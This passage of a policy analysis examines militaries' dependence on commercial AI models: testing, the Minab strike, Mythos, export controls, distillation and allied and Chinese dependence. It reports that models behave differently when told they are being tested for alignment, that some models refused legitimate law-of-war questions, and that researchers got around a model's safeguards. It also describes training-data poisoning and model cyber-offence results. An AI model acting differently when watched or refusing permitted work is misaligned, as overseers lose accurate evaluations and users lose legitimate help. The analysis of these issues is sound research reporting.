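The NSA's reliance on Mythos suggests that smaller models are not adequate for every task. People may also make more requests if each one is cheaper. If each request needed a tenth of the computing power but staff and their agents made 20 times as many, total demand would double. Stanley's description of an "insatiable appetite" among users suggests that this could happen, though he was also making a case for more capacity.

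A small model may be most valuable as a backup on separate hardware. In the earlier example of three models on one cloud, adding a local model that can handle only 80% of the tasks cuts the share of tasks that no available model can do from about 1% to about 0.2%, because the local model keeps working when the cloud is down. Adding a fourth frontier model on the same cloud would make almost no difference.

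## What follows when military capability tracks civilian demand

Businesses and consumers pay for most AI research, so their needs largely determine which abilities improve and when. The systems a military buys may therefore suit office work better than combat. They may also have powerful abilities that the military never asked for and that its rivals have too. Progress may slow if civilian customers cut their spending.

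### What civilian customers contribute

The military gets a lot in return, above all cheap and quick access to frontier models.

Much of the Pentagon's work also resembles civilian work. Congress required about 1,400 reports from it in 2020, up from 500 in 2000, and Emil Michael says AI has cut the time it takes to write them "exponentially", according to Fortune (2026). His claim is hard to check, but commercial chatbots are good at drafting reports. Most users of the GenAI.mil portal presumably do this kind of work.

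Civilian users also find faults. Suppose a model makes a certain dangerous mistake once in every million requests. A team that tries 10,000 prompts before release has about a 1% chance of seeing it. A public service that answers 100 million requests a day, more than any purely military product handles, will make it about 100 times a day, and some customers will complain.

Civilian users find only the faults they run into, and few of them ask a model to identify a missile launcher in a blurred radar image or rely on it while an enemy plants false reports to mislead it.

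### The early case against commercial models in combat

Khlaaf, West and Whittaker argued in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that commercial models were unfit for surveillance and targeting. Engineers who build safety-critical equipment normally make narrow claims that a test could disprove, for example that a sensor recognises a given vehicle at a given distance with at most a given number of errors. Developers of general-purpose models seldom make such claims, because customers can use the models for almost anything.

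Their second objection was about traceability. Militaries require a record of every component and its origin so they can tell whether somebody has tampered with a system. A commercial model learns from huge numbers of web pages and from the ratings of many paid workers, and nobody can account for all of them. An enemy could plant misleading pages or recruit one of the workers. It could also practise attacks on the public version of a model, since an attack that works on one model often works on others.

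Khlaaf and her co-authors wanted governments to study whether militaries could build separate models without commercial sources. They accepted that a separate model would still make mistakes and could leak its training data.

They quoted the Navy's chief information officer, who did not recommend commercial models for operations. Less than two years later, Claude was being used to help choose targets in Iran. Their worries about traceability and shared weaknesses still apply, because the military now uses models closely related to ones anybody can rent. Their claim that neural networks cannot solve tasks outside their training data looks weaker now that general-purpose models have advanced so far. As they acknowledged, their main examples of harm, Israeli targeting systems used in Gaza, were not general-purpose models.

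### Tests on military tasks

Researchers have since begun testing models on military questions. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, rules of engagement and military ethics. The best model scored about 95% and the weakest 81%. Most of the models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may well do better.

But a high score on this test is only modest evidence of fitness. One question describes a target whose destruction would bring a significant military advantage but probably kill 15 civilians. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the unit takes feasible precautions. A model can choose that answer without judging whether 15 deaths would be excessive, which is what the commander has to decide.

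The test also revealed a side effect of training models for the public. A few models refused legitimate questions, apparently because phrases such as "hostile intent" triggered their safeguards against violence. Refusals were rare but tended to occur on questions about when to fire or how to treat detainees. The Pentagon may have had such cases in mind when it sought a model that seldom refuses.

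*WARBENCH* (2026) tested nine leading models on military decisions and found serious gaps in legal compliance. Reliability depended on how far engineers had compressed a model to fit limited hardware, and closed models consistently beat open ones. These results weaken the case for small local models as a backup. A headquarters would need to test the compressed version it plans to use, since it may not perform as well as the original.

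Models may also behave differently when they know they are being tested. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) asked 20 recent models, including ones from OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic, to imagine leading a country that might start a war. Each model rated its willingness to start the war from 0 to 100 for 32 combinations of five facts: the chance of success, domestic support, civilian casualties, military casualties and economic cost. Each combination appeared ten times in a plain version and ten times with an added sentence telling the model that this was a test of its alignment with human values.

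That sentence cut average willingness from about 21 to 7, and every model's score fell. In the plain version, the chance of success was the strongest influence on 17 of the 20 models. With the added sentence, civilian casualties became the strongest influence on 12. Relative to the spread of each model's own scores, however, civilian casualties counted for about as much as before, while the chance of success and domestic support counted for less, so it is not clear that the models gave civilian casualties more weight.

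The scenario has little detail, and real planners do not ask a chatbot to rate a war out of 100, so the scores are a poor guide to how a model would behave inside a targeting system. The experiment is better evidence about testing. If an official tells a model that it is being tested, the model could behave differently once deployed from the way it did when it was approved. Testers can reduce this risk by making their tests look like ordinary work, but this requires realistic military data, which commercial developers usually lack.

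### Errors in use

There is much less evidence from operations. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) cites evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps in which Maven identified objects correctly 60% of the time, against 84% for human analysts. Those figures date from 2024 and measure image recognition, not the performance of later language models. Kane and Chaudhry argue that nobody outside the programme can tell whether the gap has closed, although the military later used Maven throughout the war with Iran.

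They also cite HalluLens, a benchmark on which frontier models gave false answers to between 27% and 85% of short factual questions. Maven's error rates, which nobody has published, are probably much lower, because the benchmark is from 2025 and Maven gives its models documents to work from.

The most often mentioned incident is the American missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, which killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Many accounts blame AI, but the original reporting, which has changed over time, supports a narrower conclusion.

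On 11 March The New York Times (2026) reported the preliminary findings of a military investigation. The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring Iranian base. Officers at US Central Command had worked out the target's coordinates from outdated data from the Defense Intelligence Agency. According to The Decoder, the Los Angeles Times later reported that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note because the military's systems were not connected.

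Sources told CNN in July that officers had ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says the warnings were built into the software for developing targets. Kane and Chaudhry, writing in August, thought the evidence pointed to broad targeting failures rather than a distinct AI error.

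A Bloomberg investigation in September attributed a larger role to AI. It cited officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review, who listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with old satellite images, flawed intelligence and staff cuts. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter post about the investigation, overstates these findings in its headline. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. The Pentagon had still not published its inquiry.

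Even if Maven recommended the site, it is unclear whether a language model, older software or a database entry was responsible. An out-of-date record can mislead a person as easily as a model. The stronger criticism is that AI sped up the selection of targets, but apparently nobody made sure that the checking kept up. Central Command used Claude and Maven to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking the age of the intelligence behind each one took half an hour, the checks would have needed about 21 people working around the clock.

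Building a system for the military would not remove this danger. In 2003 Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British aircraft and an American one over Iraq, killing three aircrew. Patriot was a narrow military system with decades of testing, but its crews had learned to trust its automatic mode. Kane and Chaudhry argue from this case that a newer and less predictable technology needs at least as much testing. The case also suggests that how crews are trained, and how much time they have, can matter as much as whether the product began in a civilian market.

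### Who checks a new model

A military can make up for a poor fit by testing each product for its planned military use. The Pentagon has been losing the staff who do this while speeding up its purchases. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered cuts at the office that independently oversees weapons testing. Its civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). Military Times (2026) reported that they had risen to 45 by September 2025.

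The Government Accountability Office, which audits agencies for Congress, interviewed the remaining staff for *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). They said that they now had more programmes to oversee, some outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. Their office had 173 weapons programmes on its list in 2025. It mostly deals with weapons rather than chatbots, but Kane and Chaudhry think it is one of only two offices that could plausibly take on independent testing of AI.

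The other is the Responsible AI Division, which had filled three of its 10 posts by February 2026, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). In the summer of 2025 GAO asked 10 parts of the department about one AI project each. Three did not know whether anybody would continuously monitor the system's output in use. Ten projects cannot represent the whole department, which had reported 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO recommended in October that the department address the staff shortage, and the department agreed.

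Security reviews take up much of the time before a new product reaches users. The Pentagon approved ChatGPT for unclassified work after months of security testing, according to *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (Tucker, 2026). *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026) estimates that the armed services routinely need three to six months or more to authorise software, while Hegseth's target for new models is 30 days. The reviews test whether a product endangers the network it runs on, not whether its answers are right, so a model can pass and still be bad at the job.

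The services also cannot easily rely on each other's tests. Courtney, a Navy officer, gives the example of an Air Force model that predicts engine faults. If the Navy wanted to adapt it for ships' turbines, Navy testers would start again, because the services have no common standard for what counts as enough evidence. The model might also need retraining on naval data, which may use different labels and formats.

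Hegseth responds that delay is dangerous too. "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk," he said in November 2025. Troops who wait years for a useful tool are certainly worse off, and the policy is reasonable when somebody can notice and correct a mistake, as with most reports and spreadsheets. It is much harder to defend for choosing targets, where nobody can reverse the mistake.

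### Mythos, a capability nobody ordered

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The Pentagon had not specified, funded or planned for this ability. It probably came largely from general progress in programming, because the understanding needed to repair code often also helps in breaking it. The research group Epoch AI found in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) that the model's ability to exploit flaws was a real jump, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less sure that Mythos was much better in practice at finding them.

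Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their own software. A private company was therefore deciding which organisations could repair their systems first and hold a tool that might also be used to break into other people's.

The Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk about a month earlier, barring itself from what might be the most powerful cyberweapon in existence. "Panic set in," a former official told the New York Times, whose account appeared in The Philadelphia Inquirer. The Pentagon then made an exception for the National Security Agency but kept the ban for uses such as intelligence analysis and writing code, where other models were good enough.

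The agency used Mythos to patch the Pentagon's own systems. Officials said it was also looking for weaknesses in networks in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and testing whether Mythos could get into highly protected ones. A recently departed official said that stopping this work would have amounted to "unilateral disarmament".

The episode suggests that officials can badly misjudge what the military will lose by excluding a developer. In February they could compare Claude with ChatGPT and Gemini and reasonably conclude that the military would manage without Claude, but they could not assess models that did not exist yet. The Pentagon had asked Anthropic in its 2025 contract to warn it of such surprises, but the two sides were in court by the time Mythos appeared.

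The best reply is that the military lost little. The National Security Agency got access, and competitors were likely to catch up. If Mythos was seven months ahead of the trend, other models should have reached the same level by about November. A traditional procurement programme would hardly have done better, because nobody could have written a requirement for an ability they didn't expect. A military that can buy commercial models gets such abilities at almost no extra cost.

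A military's enemies may also use AI developed for civilian markets. CIA director John Ratcliffe has compared AI's abilities to "digital nuclear weapons", but only states have ever held nuclear weapons. In August 2026 the administration told leading developers that it would check new models for their ability to break into classified systems or help make biological weapons. It exempted open models, even though anybody can adapt those.

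### How long a lead lasts

A general-purpose AI model is harder to keep from rivals than a stealth aircraft. The Modern War Institute notes that AI chips are sold worldwide and that leading laboratories publish many of their methods, which others quickly copy and improve. A rival can rent the same model or download an open-weight one that is nearly as good.

Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, worries mainly about distillation, in which a developer sends many questions to a strong model and trains a weaker one to give similar answers. This requires only an ordinary paid account, so restrictions on chip exports do not prevent it. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this. A White House memo quoted in the Washington Examiner's *Understanding the Pentagon's push to become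 an 'AI-first fighting force'* describes "industrial-scale" campaigns. According to a teaching page from the Royal Australian Air Force, Chinese researchers use distillation for surveillance, cyber warfare and targeting.

Elbaum's figure for the cost of distillation leaves out the expense of training the base model. He compares a 2023 Stanford experiment that cost $600 with the $82,000 spent to train Meta's model Llama, but the Stanford team started with a Llama model that Meta had already trained. The $600 paid only for teaching it to imitate an OpenAI model's answers. A distiller still needs a good base model and a fair amount of computing power. Elbaum says it would be difficult to measure how much of China's progress comes from distillation, though he thinks a significant part very likely does.

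The best downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. For hacking, Epoch AI estimated a larger gap of six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). Both estimates rely on benchmarks, which developers can train for, so the practical gap may be longer. Developers also keep some models from general release, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview.

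A military's actual lead also depends on how quickly each side fields a model. It equals the gap between the models, plus the rival's fielding time, minus the military's own. The table uses fielding times of one month, Hegseth's target, and six months, which is within Courtney's estimate for authorising software.

| Pentagon's time to field | Rival's time to field | Lead with a three-month gap | Lead in hacking with a gap of six to seven months |
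|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1 month | 3 months | 6 to 7 months |
| 1 month | 6 months | 8 months | 11 to 12 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | Rival leads by 2 months | 1 to 2 months |
| 6 months | 6 months | 3 months | 6 to 7 months |

With gaps this short, cutting five months from the Pentagon's own process would matter more than a three-month lead in models. That supports Hegseth's emphasis on speed, provided the military can use what it fields. Kane and Chaudhry argue that competition depends on how widely a force adopts AI, and that commanders won't rely on an untested model.

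Experience is also harder to copy than a model. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, said in Axios' *Anthropic ban may threaten the military's AI advantage over China* (2026) that extensive operational experience was one of the American military's biggest advantages over China's, and that using AI in Venezuela and Iran had added to it. A downloaded model comes without Maven's data connections or staff who know when to distrust it. Elbaum largely agrees, and wants the Pentagon to keep adapting models with fresh data from each theatre. Rivals cannot get that data by questioning a public chatbot.

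Elbaum's more unusual proposal is to delay public releases. Pentagon staff inside the laboratories would watch for important advances, and the government would pay a developer to let the military use a new model first. Elbaum anticipates the objection that a rival could start copying a model within days of its release. He replies that developers release new models every four to six months, so a head start would let the military move to the next model by the time a rival had copied the last one.

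The plan would give up some of the main benefits of buying commercially. The military would be using a model before millions of civilians had tried it, so it would have to find more of the faults itself. The plan could also be expensive. OpenAI's revenue averaged about $1.1 billion a month in 2025. A delay would cost only part of that, because customers could keep using older models, but a developer that fell behind a competitor might lose customers for much longer. The plan makes little sense for a model that is slightly better at writing reports, and most sense for an ability like that of Mythos, where a few months' warning would let defenders repair their systems.

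### If civilian spending fell

Military users of AI also depend on investor confidence. Industry reportedly invested more than $250 billion in AI in 2024, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). If Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta cut their planned capital spending for 2026 by a fifth, the military could not replace the lost money, which would be up to about $148 billion, or five times what the Pentagon requested for its AI Arsenal.

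Developers are exposed in a different way. OpenAI's 2025 revenue would have covered just over two-thirds of its research spending, even if it had no other costs, so it relied on outside investment. Its revenue may have grown considerably since then, but a company in that position still needs investors to believe in future civilian sales.

The military would not notice a slump at once, because the chips and the models already installed on classified networks would keep working. The next generation would arrive late or offer smaller improvements, and small suppliers that depend on venture capital might close. Developers might also maintain their research but redirect it towards whatever customers still paid for, much as GlobalFoundries did with chips.

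A downturn would also have some advantages for a military buyer. Chips, electricity and engineers would become easier to get, easing the shortages of 2026, and the Pentagon would have more bargaining power. After the telecoms crash of the early 2000s, customers could cheaply use fibre-optic cable that bankrupt companies had laid. AI chips go out of date much faster than cable, but the buildings and power connections would keep their value.

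Rivals would probably slow down as well. A country that relies on copying American models would have fewer new ones to copy, so the United States might keep its relative position even as absolute progress slowed. That would be less likely if a rival government paid for research through the slump.

A developer short of money might drop the classified edition of its model because it serves few customers and needs separate staff, or keep it because government contracts continue when other customers leave. The Pentagon could pay to preserve such an edition and its staff, but frontier research would be harder to fund. The Pentagon's entire fiscal year 2026 budget request for AI and autonomous systems was smaller than OpenAI's research spending in 2025.

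## What allied states and China face

A Danish or Japanese defence ministry can buy much the same AI as the Pentagon, but it then depends on both the American company that supplies it and the US government. The company sets the price and conditions of use, and decides when to retire old models. The government can order the company to stop serving foreign customers. A second American supplier would protect the ministry if one company withdrew, but not if the US government restricted them all.

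A foreign government also lacks the Pentagon's bargaining tools, such as threatening an American company with the Defense Production Act or offering it a US security clearance. The surveillance limits that Anthropic defended and OpenAI later obtained protect Americans but not an ally's citizens.

### Who has the computing power and the models

Epoch AI estimated that in May 2025 the United States hosted about three-quarters of the computing performance in the world's known AI clusters, and China about 15%. Woodward and Rogoyski put the two countries' combined share at about 90%, citing an April 2026 CNAS index. All 50 of the top-ranked foundation models in that index came from the two countries. Stanford University's AI Index listed 40 notable models from American institutions in 2024, 15 from Chinese institutions and three from European. A model outside the top 50 may still be good enough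 for much military work.

Most national AI programmes still leave a country dependent on American firms. About 70% of the projects in the CNAS index have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly put about $148 billion into AI since early 2024, but it uses American chips and had to accept limits on its cooperation with China. The European Union plans "gigafactories", computing centres with about 100,000 processors each, while one xAI site already has about 550,000 accelerators. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the European Commission's president spoke of building seven gigafactories for about €30 billion. Europe would still have to import the chips for them.

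### The export directive of June 2026

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share an underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos went only to trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Amazon researchers found a way around some of Fable's safeguards, and the government learned of their report, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

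On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The order took effect immediately, and the company disabled both models for everyone, as it announced that day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic later explained that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality. Its other models kept working, but businesses and government users in allied countries lost access to these two without warning, including those who used them through the large cloud platforms.

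The government restored access in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos, and Anthropic said the government had approved a set of American organisations that run critical infrastructure. On 30 June the Commerce Department wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for Mythos or Fable, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable returned worldwide the next day. Ya Libnan's *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Anthropic was still negotiating wider access to Mythos, which it had planned to offer to 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, and that the Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again.

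The controls are gone, but no court has ruled on their legal basis. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says the order was novel in treating a model itself as a controlled item and remote use of it as an export. The Commerce Department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was generally not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to extend the law to remote access. The order also relied partly on a rule about military intelligence users in named countries such as China and Russia, but it applied to every foreigner. An American customer with staff in Canada sued but dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it.

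A November 2026 rule formally removed the export classification for AI model weights, but this gives allies little protection because the June letter had not relied on that classification. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* (2026) warns that, until Congress acts, the US government can suspend a developer's main product at short notice.

The shutdown probably did little direct military harm. Fable had been on sale for three days, so no defence ministry could have built much around it, and no allied force is publicly known to have lost a capability it was using. Reiners (2026), in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, considers European fears overblown. He describes the order as a hasty response to a reported security flaw and argues that Washington has ways to coerce an ally that would hurt the United States less than shutting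 off its own most profitable companies.

He is probably right about the motive, but an accidental cut-off would also be dangerous during a war. The reason for this cut-off seems to have been fairly weak. Anthropic tested several less capable models and found that all of them could produce the one attack demonstration that had caused concern. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but if it is correct, allies cannot easily predict what would prompt another order. Developers earn a growing share of their revenue abroad, which gives them a reason to keep foreign customers connected, but that did not prevent the cut-off in June.

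Allies have since asked for guarantees and received few. The G7 discussed a "trusted partner" scheme. When the EU joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, its senior digital official made guaranteed access his main request but did not get it, according to Reiners. The EU did receive informal assurances that it would not have to copy American export controls, for example on ASML's chipmaking machines. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that only a few countries, including the United Kingdom, could evaluate Mythos at first. In July, two people told CNBC that the Trump administration was deciding which organisations could use the newest models, but a White House official denied that the administration approved releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

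### Starlink in Ukraine

SpaceX switched on Starlink, its satellite internet service, in Ukraine within days of Russia's invasion in February 2022, and the Ukrainian army came to rely on it. That September, Ukraine asked Elon Musk to extend coverage to the waters off Crimea, where it wanted to attack the Russian fleet with naval drones. Musk refused. Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023) said Musk had ordered existing coverage switched off, but Isaacson corrected this after publication.

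Musk said that agreeing would have made SpaceX complicit in a major act of war. He later said that American sanctions prevented the company from serving Crimea without government approval. If so, Ukraine needed the consent of both the company and the US government.

Reuters reported a more serious episode in *Musk ordered shutdown of Starlink satellite service as Ukraine retook territory from Russia* (2025). Its sources said Musk told engineers to cut coverage in parts of southern Ukraine, including Kherson, during a counter-offensive in late September 2022. At least 100 terminals reportedly lost service, and a Ukrainian official said an attempt to surround a Russian position stalled. SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

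Even if only the Crimean refusal happened, one executive decided where an army could use its communications in an operation. The case is weaker evidence of what a supplier would do under a full military contract, because the Pentagon did not announce its own contract for Ukraine's service until June 2023. Starlink is also harder to back up than AI, since Ukraine could store a copy of an open-weight model but not of a satellite network.

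The same control has since helped Ukraine. In February 2026 SpaceX and the Ukrainian government began blocking unregistered terminals, which cut off Russian units that had been using smuggled ones.

### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In August 2025 The Guardian, working with +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported in *'A million calls an hour'* that Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Microsoft, whose standard terms forbid using its technology for mass surveillance of civilians, opened a review. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, told employees that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services used by a unit of Israel's defence ministry.

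As far as is known, no government asked Microsoft to do this, so a supplier can limit service to a foreign military that the supplier's own government supports. But the action was narrow, and Microsoft kept its other contracts with the ministry, including for cybersecurity. The Guardian reported that the unit had moved its data within days of the first article and planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. An Israeli official said the decision had not harmed the military's capabilities.

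Microsoft said it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's data. It learned of the possible breach of its terms from journalists. A cloud company that respects its customers' privacy may have no other way to find out, so such terms offer weak protection to the people under surveillance. The seven weeks between the article and the decision gave the military useful notice, but a company that discovers a breach itself need not give any.

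Israel had already prepared for this risk in another contract, the Nimbus cloud deal it signed with Google and Amazon in 2021. The deal reportedly bars the companies from cutting off government bodies over how they use the service. Such a clause may restrain the companies, but it would not override an American export order.

### What NATO and European governments have bought

On 25 March 2025 NATO agreed to buy a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for the headquarters that runs its operations. NATO said the purchase was among the fastest in its history, taking six months from setting out the requirement. It did not publish the price. The alliance gets a system that the American military has used in combat, and allied officers can work more easily with American ones. But NATO also takes on a dependence on Palantir that the Pentagon has found hard to reduce, and it has no authority over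 American export law.

SAFE, the EU's largest new defence fund, is meant to prevent that. Governments approved it in May 2025, and it offers up to €150 billion in loans for joint purchases. Components from outside the EU and a few partner countries may normally make up no more than 35% of a product's cost. For some advanced products, including AI, the contractor must also be able to change the design and replace restricted parts without a foreign government's permission. The older European Defence Fund has about €7.3 billion for research and development between 2021 and 2027.

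The design rule addresses the problem more directly than the 35% limit, because a system might be unable to work without a foreign model that accounts for only 5% of its cost.

Private investment is growing too. *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (Bego, 2026) cites an estimate that defence start-ups in Europe and the United States raised $7.7 billion in the first ten months of 2025, more than double the total for 2024. Helsing, a German company founded in 2021, raised €600 million in June 2025. It makes strike drones and AI software for military aircraft, so it competes more with Anduril than with OpenAI.

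The French developer Mistral is Europe's closest equivalent to the American model companies. In January 2026 France's armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that gives all its services access to Mistral's models, running on French infrastructure. Washington could not switch these models off remotely. But Mistral relies on Nvidia chips, and France is giving up some performance for this control, since no European model was in the CNAS top 50.

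| Response | If the company withdraws | If Washington orders a cut-off | What the buyer still imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| NATO's version of Maven | Exposed | Exposed | Software, updates and chips |
| SAFE's design rule | Can replace restricted parts | Can replace restricted parts | Some components, including chips |
| France's agreement with Mistral | Exposed, but France can regulate the company | Installed models should keep working | Chips |
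| A stored open-weight model | The stored copy keeps working | The stored copy keeps working | Chips and, usually, newer models |

These responses can conflict. Bego warns that countries may build sovereign systems that do not work together, which would be a serious problem for an alliance that plans to fight together. NATO could reduce this risk by agreeing on data formats, but each member would still have to decide whether to rely on the common American platform in a crisis.

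Europeans also disagree about whether to seek closer ties with American developers. One proposal is to offer cheap energy, permits and tax breaks for data centres in Europe in return for access to frontier models. Caffarra (2026), in *“Middle Power Leverage” is Vassalage with Better Branding*, argues that such deals would deepen Europe's dependence. She writes about industry, but her argument also matters for defence, because an American owner of a data centre in Europe would still have to obey American law, even if the host government had some physical control over the machines.

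### What a smaller state gains from open weights

A government can run a downloaded open-weight model on a classified network, adapt it to its own language and test it for as long as it likes, and nobody can withdraw its copy. Having this alternative may also help the government get better terms from American suppliers.

The best of these models are now strong. China's Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. British and American government testers had it attack a simulated corporate network that took 32 steps to penetrate. Woodward and Rogoyski report that it reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished six or seven times in ten. On a harder test of exploiting 41 software flaws, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best closed models gained it about 20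 times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary customer would see a smaller gap.

Getting the hardware to run a model is harder than downloading it. At one byte per parameter, one copy of Kimi K3 needs about 2,800 gigabytes of memory, or 35 Nvidia H100s. Mistral Large 3, an open-weight model from December 2025 with 675 billion parameters, needs nine. A ministry would need several copies to serve many users at once. If a government waits until a crisis starts to buy its chips, Washington may already have restricted those too.

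A stored model also becomes outdated, because its owner can adapt it but probably cannot match the next generation. China could stop its companies from publishing newer models, and the United States might object to allies using them. Reports in July 2026 suggested that the US administration was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, and an ally that used them for defence could come under similar pressure. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore warn governments not to count on continued access to a download site.

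### China's version

China's government has much more formal power over its AI companies. Military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping made a national strategy in 2015, aims to move technology, people and money between the civilian economy and the armed forces. A 2017 law requires organisations to assist state intelligence work. Unlike Anthropic, no large Chinese developer is known to have publicly refused a military use.

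*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. At least 1,560 organisations won contracts, and 338 of them won two or more. State-owned defence groups and research institutes with long military ties were the leading winners, but nearly three-quarters of the 338 were what the study calls nontraditional vendors, mostly small private firms that sell largely to civilians and report no state ownership.

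The Chinese military buys from a fairly wide range of companies, though perhaps not the ones foreigners would expect. The contract records leave out secret contracts, and the number of awards does not show how much money each firm received or whether its product worked.

The awards also predate the spread of DeepSeek's open-weight models in early 2025. Later that year Reuters found a dozen military tenders that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Alibaba's Qwen (*Robot dogs and AI drone swarms*, 2025). The state arms maker Norinco had shown a military vehicle that it said ran on DeepSeek. An American official told Reuters that procurement records mentioned DeepSeek more than 150 times, but that count also included the wider defence industry.

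The same official alleged that DeepSeek works with the military, but these tenders do not prove it, because anyone, including the armed forces, can download its models without permission. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese military researchers had also adapted an early version of Meta's Llama, an American model, for intelligence work, although Meta's terms prohibited military use.

### China's dependence on chips

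Beijing can direct DeepSeek but not Nvidia, TSMC or ASML. American export controls have limited China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and Chinese chipmakers cannot buy ASML's most advanced machines. Reuters found recent patents from Chinese military researchers that referred to Nvidia's A100, a chip covered by those controls, but could not tell whether the researchers had bought the chips before the controls took effect.

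Washington relaxed the controls for some Nvidia chips in 2025, reasoning that a ban would hand the market to Huawei, China's main chip designer, but in November 2026 it restricted Chinese companies' use of chips in other countries. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that they know will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already provide this much have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

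The Chinese military is very unlikely to send secret data to a rented data centre in Malaysia, so the rule should have little effect on the models it already runs. The rule would mainly affect developers that train their models abroad. If the controls work, the military's next models will arrive later or be weaker.

State control can make this worse. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that Chinese officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train a new model on Huawei's chips, but the attempt failed and DeepSeek returned to Nvidia's, delaying the release. A government that pushes a developer to use domestic chips may reduce its dependence on foreign ones in the long run, but its military gets a worse supply of models in the meantime.

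Closer control also has a commercial cost. A Chinese company known to serve the military may end up on an American blacklist, as the laser-sensor maker Hesai did, and lose foreign customers whose purchases fund its research. Some of the most capable firms therefore have a reason to avoid military work, or at least to hide it.

China has largely removed the risk that a domestic developer will refuse to serve its military, but it still depends on foreign firms and governments for advanced chips and the machines that make them. European states share some of that dependence, though they have one source of leverage that China lacks, because ASML, which makes chipmaking machines, is Dutch. This leverage would help little if the United States suddenly cut off their access to American AI services. An American order can stop a service the same day, while a ban on selling new chipmaking machines would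 take months or years to hurt the United States.

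## What contracts, law and public investment can change

Governments cannot quickly create a new chip industry or frontier developer, but they can change the terms on which they rely on existing ones. The United States has the most room to do this because most of its suppliers are subject to US law. Its options range from contract clauses to government-owned data centres, and they solve different problems. A contract can give an agency the right to test a model without giving it the chips to run the model on, and building a data centre does not stop a model from refusing a lawful order.

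### Agreements outside the ordinary rules

The Pentagon's contracting process put off the AI executives Bowne interviewed. Congress lets the department avoid much of that process by using other transaction agreements, which are exempt from most ordinary procurement rules. OpenAI's 2025 award was one of these. Ordinary contracts include many standard clauses on accounting, audits and intellectual property, but under these agreements the two sides negotiate those terms. If companies competed for a prototype agreement and the winner completes the prototype successfully, the Pentagon can order the product in quantity without a second competition.

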